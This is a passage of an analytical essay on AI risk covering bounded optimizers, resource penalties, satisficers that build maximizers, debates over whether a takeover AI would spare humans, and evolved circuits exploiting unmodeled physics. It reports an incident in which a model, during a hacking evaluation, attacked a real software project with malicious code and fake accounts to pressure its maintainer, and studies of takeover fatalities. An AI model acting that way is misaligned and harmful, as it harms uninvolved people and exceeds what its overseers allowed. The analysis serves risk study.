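His main evidence is that language models understand morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in one of Russell's scenarios. It refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. It had supplied the limits missing from his badly specified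 goal. GPT-4o also rejected collecting keys without opening chests.

The refusal is good evidence that such a model represents people and what harms them. But the model loses nothing by answering a hypothetical question, whereas it may fail a task by refusing to harm someone.

### A model that attacked real people

An incident in July 2026 tested the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running a routine test of hacking ability. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and found that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test.

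In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on). AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated replications of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

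Thorstad's argument depends on knowledge about people changing what a system does. Here the model had that knowledge, or could at least produce it when asked, but it often didn't stop the attack. A system can represent a person, and even correctly describe what would harm them, without giving the harm enough weight to change its plan.

Another possible explanation for the attacks is that the model believed its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often reasoned that they were simulated as part of the test, and gave invalid justifications. If the model was convinced of this, its attacks reveal little about how it treats people it believes are real. But a mistaken belief about simulation doesn't easily explain attacks in situations where the model, when asked, said real people would be harmed, unless it reached different conclusions when answering the question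 and when carrying out the task.

The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

None of this establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The model was working on a hacking exercise with some of its safeguards off, and its target was one software project. It was not gathering resources without limit, and Thorstad could fairly reply that pressuring a maintainer is very far from disempowering humanity. Clark, who is much more worried than Thorstad, also treats it as an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent being shut down as undesirable. But the incident weakens the inference that a system that understands morality will act with restraint,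 which Thorstad relies on when he argues that capable systems are unlikely to be dangerously misaligned.

Almost all the evidence from language models concerns systems that represent people. These models learn from human writing, so they acquire concepts such as harm, permission and fairness, whether or not those concepts govern what they do. Developers can appeal to these concepts in instructions and train a model to give them more weight. Developers can do neither with a program that searches over factory layouts and has no representation of people. Neither Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o nor the attack by Mythos 5 is a good guide to how such a program would behave.

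The tree-harvesting agent is a closer comparison, although it operated in a small artificial world and could do little except chop. It stripped that world of its trees without any concept of people or harm. The language model's attack depended on knowing a great deal about people, including that a maintainer may eventually give in when several seemingly different users keep making the same request. A system ignorant of people would lack the moral knowledge that Thorstad hopes will restrain it, but it also couldn't have come up with the fake accounts.

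## The case that narrow, bounded optimizers have no drive to expand

Sharadin's customer wants one stick of gum, and a million dollars wouldn't help him get it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that practically all useful AI could have goals of this kind. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translating a book or designing a machine part. Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but none would plan beyond its own task.

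Drexler borrows Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk usually cite it to show that a very intelligent system could have an absurd or lethal goal, but Drexler points out that the goal could equally be a small one. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and extra intelligence would improve the translation without enlarging the goal. Gathering resources would only slow the system down. Drexler therefore limits instrumental convergence to goals of indefinite scope and duration.

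A goal can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no point at which the machine has enough computing power. Similarly, the valley planner deals only with ball bearings and still clears the town.

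Drexler also disputes the idea that stronger optimization makes a system more dangerous. Designing for one purpose removes what another needs, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Developers who optimize a translation system for both quality and cost will likewise remove any ability to plan a vehicle's route, because it uses computing power and adds nothing to the translation. This argument holds only if the objective is bounded and penalizes resource use and effects outside the task, since optimization wouldn't favor removing extra abilities that carry no penalty.

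He would limit a system's task but not its knowledge of people. A good translator, for example, needs to know about human motives, sports and history.

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared before most of today's large general models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that its account of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This weakens the comparison with the race car, because a model that translates a sentence may also be able to write code and break into computers. A narrow assignment doesn't confine a system whose abilities go far beyond it. During a hacking exercise, for example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project that had nothing to do with the exercise.

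Drexler concedes that even if no service has a drive to expand, the organizations that use the services may pursue money, hardware and land as hard as ever. A company could run a planner that stops at 100 crates, then run it again for the next valley, and the next. Drexler compares such tendencies to tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. That distinction might matter little to people living in the next valley. He also warns that people may deliberately build open-ended agents. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the money flowing into certain accounts. Such a system could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

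### Leaving people out of the model

Some researchers would instead limit what a system knows. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people. Such a system would know little or nothing about people, but they don't claim that this would keep it from taking people's resources. Their case is mostly about deception and error.

In one thought experiment, engineers use an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They test it on data from invented cities, and its designs look good. If the AI has a model of what people approve of, the designs may look good because it has learned what its judges like. If it models only transit, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. The same reasoning applies to a layout that clears a town. A planner with no model of people's approval couldn't anticipate objections, so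 it wouldn't disguise the ten demolished plots, though the manager would still have to notice them.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs in a system with a detailed model of people, because its design is close to that of a system that manipulates them. If it has an accurate record of what people value, a single sign error could make it pursue the opposite, and other actors could threaten what people value to extract concessions from it. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

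Only one of their examples involves resources, and only by implication. In it, the designers intend a bounded task, but the system mistakenly ends up optimizing an objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that objective were something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than something connected with human preferences. Ignorance of people guards against the case where the objective's sign is reversed and the system might keep people alive in order to frustrate them. An unlimited puzzle solver, however, is more or less Minsky's machine. It might kill everyone for computing hardware, and its ignorance of people would do nothing to prevent that.

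Building a system without a model of people may even make it more likely to damage things they care about. As Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, somebody has to write out such a system's objective explicitly, and explicit objectives usually leave out some of those things. The theorems about omitted attributes show how badly this can end when the omitted things compete for resources.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers a related proposal, STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting its internals to check that it never considers anything else. If it did not model human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick people. But Hubinger expects that the best such systems, in the limit, would still have convergent instrumental goals that set them against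 people. The proposal's safety therefore depends on keeping the outside world out of the model's reasoning.

Garrabrant returned to the subject in an early 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant thought it might be much easier to align a very capable system that works only on physics, because overseers might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. They would have far more trouble telling a system that is manipulating them from one that is honestly trying to help. Shah agreed that AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But Shah would have bet against training a good general scientific reasoner this way, because learning from people how to reason is much easier than starting from nothing.

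AlphaFold is at least as good an example for Drexler. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and then the task is over. It doesn't try to acquire resources such as power stations, more because its task ends there than because it has no information about people.

### Four kinds of bound

The resource argument has four premises: the system can do better with more resources, it gains more from people's resources than it loses by taking them, nothing in its goal counts against taking them, and it can take them. Different bounds affect different premises.

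A limit on the *task* means the goal can be completed. The planner that needs 100 crates gains nothing from the 101st, so the first premise fails. But it fails completely only if the planner is certain of reaching 100. If a flood is possible, the town's land could be useful as a reserve.

A limit on the *time horizon* affects the second premise. If the score covers only this year's crates and clearing the town takes two years, clearing it would use resources without adding to the score. Short horizons can also do harm, because they remove reasons to conserve. The forest optimizer spared most of its trees for 29 years only because its score covered 30. One scored on a single year's wood would cut them all down immediately.

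Designers can limit resources in two ways. They can give a system a fixed allotment and no means of getting more, which removes the ability that the fourth premise requires. Or they can charge it for resources, which leaves the ability in place but makes taking resources count against the goal, so the third premise no longer holds. Drexler expects future systems for studying cancer to run their experiments in particular laboratories. The cancer-curing AI that Soares describes has much the same task but no fixed allotment, and it covers the biosphere with laboratories.

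The last limit is on the *degree of optimization*. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above some threshold, without looking for the best one. This limit leaves all four premises in place, but they lead to catastrophe only when the system picks its highest-scoring plan, which a satisficer needn't do. It may leave the town standing or clear it, depending on which acceptable plan its search reaches first.

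### What a small charge can do

Suppose a goal is worth 1 if the system achieves it and nothing otherwise, and the system already has a 0.99 chance of success. Taking over one more power station would raise that chance to 0.999, a gain of only 0.009 in expected value. The system will still take the station if doing so has no downside, so even a system with a modest-sounding goal can expand.

With a 0.01 penalty for taking the station, the system would score 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989 by taking it. That is less than the 0.99 it scores without the station, so it leaves the station alone.

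The charge also limits the total. If the present chance of success is *p*, additional resources can never add more than 1 − *p*, however many there are. At a charge of *c* for each unit, the system never has a reason to take more than

(1 − *p*)/*c*

units. A system with a 0.2 chance of success and a charge of 0.01 for each power station might take dozens, but never more than 80. Hard tasks therefore leave more room for expansion than easy ones, though still far less than a planet's worth.

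An open-ended goal has no such ceiling. The town's ten plots are worth 12 crates to the original planner, or 1.2 crates each. If the charge is one crate per plot, the planner takes all ten and keeps taking similar plots for as long as it can find them. To stop the planner, the charge has to exceed what each plot yields, and better technology may keep raising that yield.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume in their model that having more resources never hurts the agent, because it only widens the agent's choices. A penalty on resources makes that assumption false, so their theorems no longer apply as they stand.

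A charge on land protects a town whether or not the system knows that people exist, provided the charge applies to land the system seizes as well as land it buys. But a charge on resources doesn't cover damage. Treating the water from the valley's pits takes energy, so a charge on energy gives the planner one more reason to leave the water untreated and poison the river. Drexler would add a second charge for unintended effects that matter to people, a kind of impact penalty.

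### A satisficer that builds a maximizer

One plan for making 100 crates is to write a second program that makes as many crates as possible and put it in charge of the valley. The second program would almost certainly produce the first 100, so a satisficer that requires only a 0.99 chance of success could accept this plan. The limit on the first program's optimization would not apply to the second.

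Hubinger raises a similar problem for STEM AI. A model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. He suggests either preventing the model from doing any optimization of its own or ensuring that all its optimization is *myopic*, meaning that it considers nothing beyond the current step or episode. He hopes that leaving people out of the model would make myopia easier to enforce.

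Drexler considers it circular to argue that a collection of services would turn itself into a wilful agent to pursue instrumental goals, because it would need to have those goals already. That is a fair answer to the claim that a satisficer would *want* to build a maximizer, but a satisficer could also build one simply because it treats all acceptable plans alike. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the threshold, one of them builds a maximizer, and the system picks at random. The risk in a single run is 0.1%, but over 1,000 runs the chance that at least one builds a maximizer is about 63%.

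Penalizing resource use works better. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 points per power station, and a maximizer would take over 10,000 of them. The plan to build that maximizer then loses 100 points in pursuit of a goal worth 1, which puts it far below any sensible threshold. But the penalty has to cover everything used by whatever the system builds. If it covers only the system's own consumption, the highest-scoring plan is to hand the work to a program that isn't penalized, and the penalty makes matters worse.

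This still requires the system to predict what the program it creates will do. It also helps less with tasks the system can't manage by itself, because an ordinary plan may fall short of the threshold, which may tempt the designers to lower the penalty. A firmer safeguard is to give the system no actions for writing or launching programs, though that would rule out many jobs people now give to AI.

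### The proofs of 2026 as a test

In Minsky's story, a machine consumes the Earth to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) retells Bostrom's version, in which the AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. AI has now helped prove the hypothesis, so we can compare the story with what happened.

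In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then took 17 hours to verify the proof formally. The search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). That is a lot for one theorem, but not an unusual amount for a large company to spend on computing.

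Anthropic had earlier asked its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed. None of the 650 ideas from the first session worked. The second session used about 60 subagents, and the two sessions together produced some 31 million tokens (fragments of words). Claude then offered to write up a lesser result it had found along the way and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This failure is arguably a closer test of Minsky's story than the eventual success, because his machine seeks the Earth's resources precisely when it can't find a proof.

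On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two Lean organizations endorsed it the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing he used, so nobody can yet compare it with Minsky's planet-sized figure.

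The proofs evidently required fewer resources than the whole Earth. They show that a system can solve problems of this difficulty within a fixed allotment of resources, and that the goal ends once the problem is solved. This is evidence against any reading of Minsky's story in which an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would naturally consume the planet in the process.

They are much weaker evidence about a searcher without bounds. People chose the problems, supplied the computers and decided when to stop, and those limits may fully explain why the searches stayed bounded. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person also steered the search. A better example of an AI working alone is Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in August, which ran for eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond a one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented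 on priorities. But this task also had a definite end, and mathematicians had proved the theorem long before.

Goals are also unusually easy to bound in mathematics. A proof checker can remove nearly all doubt about whether the system has succeeded, using very little computing. In the example, this raises *p* almost to 1, so extra resources can add hardly anything. A system trying to cure cancer or keep a city safe has no such checker. Even in mathematics, a system that scored itself on certainty alone could keep building computers in case every proof checker shared the same bug.

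Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that proving the hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI itself. Williams thinks this is possible, but finds it equally possible that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. They disagree about the fourth premise, that AI will be able to take what people have. Greater ability wouldn't give a bounded system a reason to take anything, but it would make a mistake in the bounds more harmful.

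The proofs also don't test an optimizer that lacks information about people, because Claude has a great deal of it. A program that searched for proofs and represented only formulas would have no information about people, power stations or planets, so it couldn't form Minsky's plan.

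## The case that sparing people would cost almost nothing

Even if every bound fails and an AI with open-ended goals takes control of the world, it might leave people alive, because they occupy a single planet and it could eventually have billions of galaxies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He was replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would harvest the biosphere as well as the Sun.

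### The price of a month

Most of what an AI would gain by not sparing people is time. An AI that industrialized the Earth as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year, and he regarded the energy in the biosphere as negligible by comparison.

A delay reduces the available resources because fewer galaxies remain within reach. If the number of reachable galaxies shrinks by one part in five billion a year, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, which is inside Christiano's range. A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, cites an estimate of about four billion reachable galaxies. By that estimate, one part in a billion is four galaxies, and one part in a trillion is 1/250 of a galaxy, or some 400 million stars.

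Let *g* be the fraction of its resources that the AI gains by letting people die, and *w* the largest fraction it would give up to keep them alive. It spares them if

*w* > *g*.

If *g* is one part in a billion, an AI willing to give up one part in a million of its resources for people is willing to give up a thousand times as much as it needs to. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

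A tiny preference against people would be just as decisive. Christiano therefore thought the whole question depended on which small preferences an AI would have, and he complained that Soares had barely discussed them.

He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at roughly 50%. He thought three other causes of mass death were each more likely than incidental killing by an AI that cares only about resources.

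Christiano thought the most likely reason AI would kill people was conflict between powerful AI systems. Moving a few days faster hardly changes the total resources the AIs get, but it can greatly change how they divide them. If a three-day lead decides which of two AIs gets most of the universe, an AI that stops to protect people could lose half of everything, and a tiny preference for sparing them wouldn't outweigh that loss. Christiano's second cause was a weak AI that kills people during the takeover, either to carry out threats or because it can't otherwise stop them from being dangerous. The third was an AI with preferences about something other than its total resources. It might want the Earth in particular as a data centre, be too impatient to accept a delay, or dislike people.

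### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky addressed a cruder argument in 2024, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. His reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, starts from the fraction of sunlight the Earth intercepts. At the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*². With *r* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the fraction is

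π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy income by leaving a hole for the Earth. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

Readers of the LessWrong copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One reader estimated his donations at around $100 million, roughly 0.1% of his wealth and far more than 4.5 parts in ten billion. But he chooses the causes. Yudkowsky had added that even if Arnault spent $77 each on things picked at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that.

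Another reader proposed a different analogy. You founded a company that earned $77 a year, Arnault seized it and built it into one that earns $170 billion, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. This is closer to humanity's position, since people would be asking to keep something they already had. The real Arnault might well agree, but he would do so out of sympathy, and whether an AI would have any is the point in dispute.

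Another objection was that the AI would have the rest of the reachable universe as well as the Sun. With four billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, the Earth's sunlight is about one part in 10³⁰ of the total. The month's delay is then a far larger loss than the sunlight, and Yudkowsky's fraction is much too high as a measure of the sunlight's value to an AI that expands that far.

None of this damages his main point, which he restated after the first replies. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and his wanting it would explain the purchase much better than the size of his fortune. Similarly, an AI would leave the hole only if it had some fondness for something that lives on Earth. If it did, people wouldn't need the solar system to be large, because eight billion bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that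 reaches the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that an AI with no preference for sparing people would take the sunlight. Christiano's numbers matter for an AI with a very weak preference for sparing them, but as one reader complained, the billionaire analogy doesn't address how likely an AI is to have one.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

Christiano argued that an AI would quite likely be at least slightly kind to people. People are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thought they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must therefore be confident that it would be a million times less kind than people are. He also expected an AI's preferences to be a jumble, like people's, which would give kindness many chances to appear. If an AI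 had 100 independent preferences and each had a 2% chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would be about 87%. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for treating people well.

He found one opposing argument fairly compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while people were not yet very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness often hurt its performance in training, the kindness would eventually disappear.

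Soares objected that an AI would have to care in the right way. He doubted that even humans have the preference Christiano attributed to them. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Many small preferences about people would similarly be better satisfied by something other than people as they are.

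Christiano replied that most people who found that the creatures hated their help would try helping in some other way. Doing so doesn't require a theory of what the creatures would ideally want. Soares then shifted his view slightly, allowing that there might be at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them to suit itself.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their later supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that an AI would have to care "in precisely the right way". An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Even human conservationists might remove some parasites from nature if they could. Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that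 AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive.

The researcher Carl Shulman, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's reply, thought that presenting death as nearly certain could mislead people. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the distant galaxies, so nobody should tell them death is nearly certain if it isn't. Soares answered that he had been explaining only what an indifferent AI would do. He also said that nearly all the futures he could imagine for humanity after a takeover involved something he would call death, even if an AI or an alien civilization later restored people from stored copies of their brains.

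Shulman also disputed Soares's argument that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. He thought that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person fed.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about whether a system trained on human writing would have some small preference concerning people, while Soares is more persuasive about how little such a preference would guarantee. But in many of Soares's examples, people survive in a bad or altered state, which is a different prediction from an AI killing them for their atoms.

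### Putting numbers on the deaths

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He counted it as death if an AI scanned someone's brain and ran the copy without consent, unless the person would accept this on reflection.

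Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. Keeping people only as digital copies would require the least, perhaps a trillionth. Physical shelters would require more, and preserving the Earth's environment more still, though probably less than a billionth.

He put the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at 85%. This could come from their own preferences or from deals with other civilizations that cared about humanity. He then allowed a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race, or give saving people such low priority that they never got round to it. Human organizations are bad at tiny tasks unrelated to the rest of their work. That left a roughly 70% chance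 (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motivation would exist and be enough. After adjusting for AIs that cared a great deal and for AIs that didn't want to expand quickly, he reached a 25% chance that expansion would kill a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

Killing during the takeover added about five percentage points to the chance of extinction, and AIs that actively wanted people dead or drastically altered added about four. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expected 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

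These numbers depend heavily on the 85%, which no experiment supports. One reader who thought the reasoning sound still put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. In the discussion under the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that deals would provide the incentive, assuming the AIs cared about such deals and nobody outbid the parties who wanted people spared. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill most people to perhaps 35%.

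A commenter there raised a more basic problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an optimizer that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily leave them even a small share of the universe.

Suppose an AI values each galaxy at 1 and humanity's survival at 0.5. If sparing people means giving up four galaxies, it lets them die, an outcome Thorstad would call swamping. If sparing them means giving up 1/250 of a galaxy, it keeps them alive. Whether this AI spares people therefore depends on whether doing so takes a billionth or a trillionth of the available galaxies.

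Greenblatt answered that he had meant a willingness to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however much that fraction could achieve. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That may be true of people, but the argument now also assumes that the AI's concern for humanity grows with its resources, or at least doesn't shrink relative to them.

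Levin, replying on LessWrong in 2026, thought Greenblatt's averages hid the two likely outcomes, relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin expected people to fight rather than wait while industry boiled the oceans, and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until something overwhelms them, after which deaths can rise very quickly. Air accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

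Levin gave a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance of AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of it killing fewer than 1%. These figures include futures with no takeover. Given a takeover, Levin expected 89% of people to die, which matches the first two outcomes if about half of people die in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 89%. Levin thinks few deaths are the most likely outcome overall, but expects a takeover to kill a much larger share of people than Greenblatt does.

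### An optimizer that cannot prefer people

All these arguments about slight care apply only to an AI whose model of the world includes people. For an optimizer ignorant of them, *w* in the inequality above is exactly zero, so it will let people die for a gain of one part in a trillion. Deals with other civilizations don't help, because the optimizer couldn't identify the people they wanted it to spare.

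*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects humanity to survive under superintelligence with a tiny share of the universe, but concedes that this "crucially depends" on the AIs being at least minimally aligned with human interests. It also says that endangered species suffer partly because people find it hard to notice their own effects on them. A farmer who drains a marsh may wipe out a beetle species that no biologist has described. The farmer might gladly have moved the ditch to save it, at almost no cost, but nobody knew it existed. An ignorant optimizer is in a worse position, because the farmer would at least understand a biologist's warning.

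Ignorance does rule out the threats on Christiano's list and the motives behind Greenblatt's extra four points for AIs that want people dead or altered. Expansion remains, however, and Greenblatt writes that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry. (Whether an ignorant system could ever gain that much power is another matter.)

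Levin's prediction is also weaker, because resistance wouldn't give an ignorant optimizer a reason to exterminate anyone. The optimizer might destroy one region, killing many people, but leave many others alive because the next region would take too many resources to exploit.

Whether people survive such a system depends on where the most easily extracted resources are. Suppose a desert, a town and the sea floor each hold 100 units of material, and extracting a unit takes an effort of 2 in the desert, 3 in the town and 6 on the sea floor. If the system needs 80 units, it takes them all from the desert. If it needs 150, it takes the last 50 from the town. An open-ended optimizer for which each unit is worth an effort of 5 strips the desert and the town but leaves the sea floor alone. If the town's material took an effort of 7 per unit, the town would survive in all three cases.

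People have tended to settle where resources are easy to get, near fresh water and on flat land, and their cities hold metal that is already mined and refined. An optimizer that starts out among human factories and power lines would find much of what it needs close to people, regardless of what other galaxies contain. If its first machines were on the Moon, the nearest asteroids might be easier to use than anything it had to lift off the Earth, and people could be safe for a long time even if the optimizer had never modeled them.

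## Whether the incentive reaches beyond the world an agent models

An optimizer that doesn't represent people may still destroy a town because its model includes the town's metal. If the model omits the metal too, the argument that the optimizer would destroy the town holds for only some systems.

A planner predicts what each available plan would lead to and then scores the predictions. Write *M*(*a*) for the outcome its model predicts for plan *a*, and *U* for the score. The planner prefers *a* to *b* exactly when

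*U*(*M*(*a*)) > *U*(*M*(*b*)).

The real outcomes don't appear in this comparison. If two plans differ only in how much electricity they would secure, and the model has no variable for electricity, *M*(*a*) and *M*(*b*) are equal and the planner has no reason to prefer either. A planner has an incentive to change something only if its model contains a path from its actions to that thing and from that thing to the score.

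An ordinary chess engine has no incentive to acquire electricity, because its model contains only the pieces, the rules, and a few facts such as whose turn it is. More electricity could run a larger computer and so produce better play, but no sequence of moves in the model leads to a larger computer. Suppose someone wires the board so that moving a knight to a certain square starts a generator. The engine will still evaluate that move only as chess, even if the computer is short of power. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers only because its model includes computers and how they would improve its search.

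The theorems about resources don't contradict this. The agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe knows every region and resource in its universe, so no resource lies outside its model. The theorems about power also count only the states in the model.

### Leaving out people but not land

The chess engine is harmless to people because its model leaves out everything they need. Leaving out only the people protects them much less, since the valley planner clears the town whether or not its model includes the residents. If the designers instead delete the town's ten plots from the planner's map, the planner has no reason to send an excavator onto them, regardless of who lives there.

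An agent's model can also include a resource under another name. The program that runs a data centre may have a variable for the litres of coolant available at an inlet pipe but none for the river that supplies it. If the program can open the inlet further and more coolant improves its score, it has an incentive to drain the river.

This makes it hard to protect people from a useful system by limiting what it models. A program that plans factories has to represent land, water and energy, which people also need. Its designers could leave out only the places they already knew to protect.

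### Effects without an incentive

The planner has no incentive to poison water that its model doesn't contain, but the river still carries acid from the pits into the town and poisons the water there.

This harm is often easier to stop than harm the planner has a reason to cause. If the residents install a filter, the planner won't look for a way around it, because clean water in the town doesn't change the number of crates. If they fence off land that would help the planner increase that number, it may well look for a way through the fence.

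But a planner can push something to an extreme without having any incentive to. Suppose each crate releases two kilograms of acid. Raising production from 108 crates to 120 then raises the acid from 216 kilograms to 240. As long as acid rises with production, a planner that chooses the layout with the most crates also chooses the one with the most acid.

### Circuits that used what nobody had modeled

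An optimizer can also work without a model. A company could test layouts in real valleys, keep the ones that produce the most crates, alter them slightly and test again. Two electronics experiments show what this kind of search can find.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a chip whose circuitry depends on bits loaded into its memory. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip and had no clock. Each cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer than that, which many people thought couldn't be done.

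The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with higher scores. By about the 4,100th generation, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

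Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing cells at constant values and checking whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet fixing that cell badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers intended its cells to work as logic gates, but the search had no information about that intention and used whatever physical effects the silicon produced.

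The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range it was exposed to during the search, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best string into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

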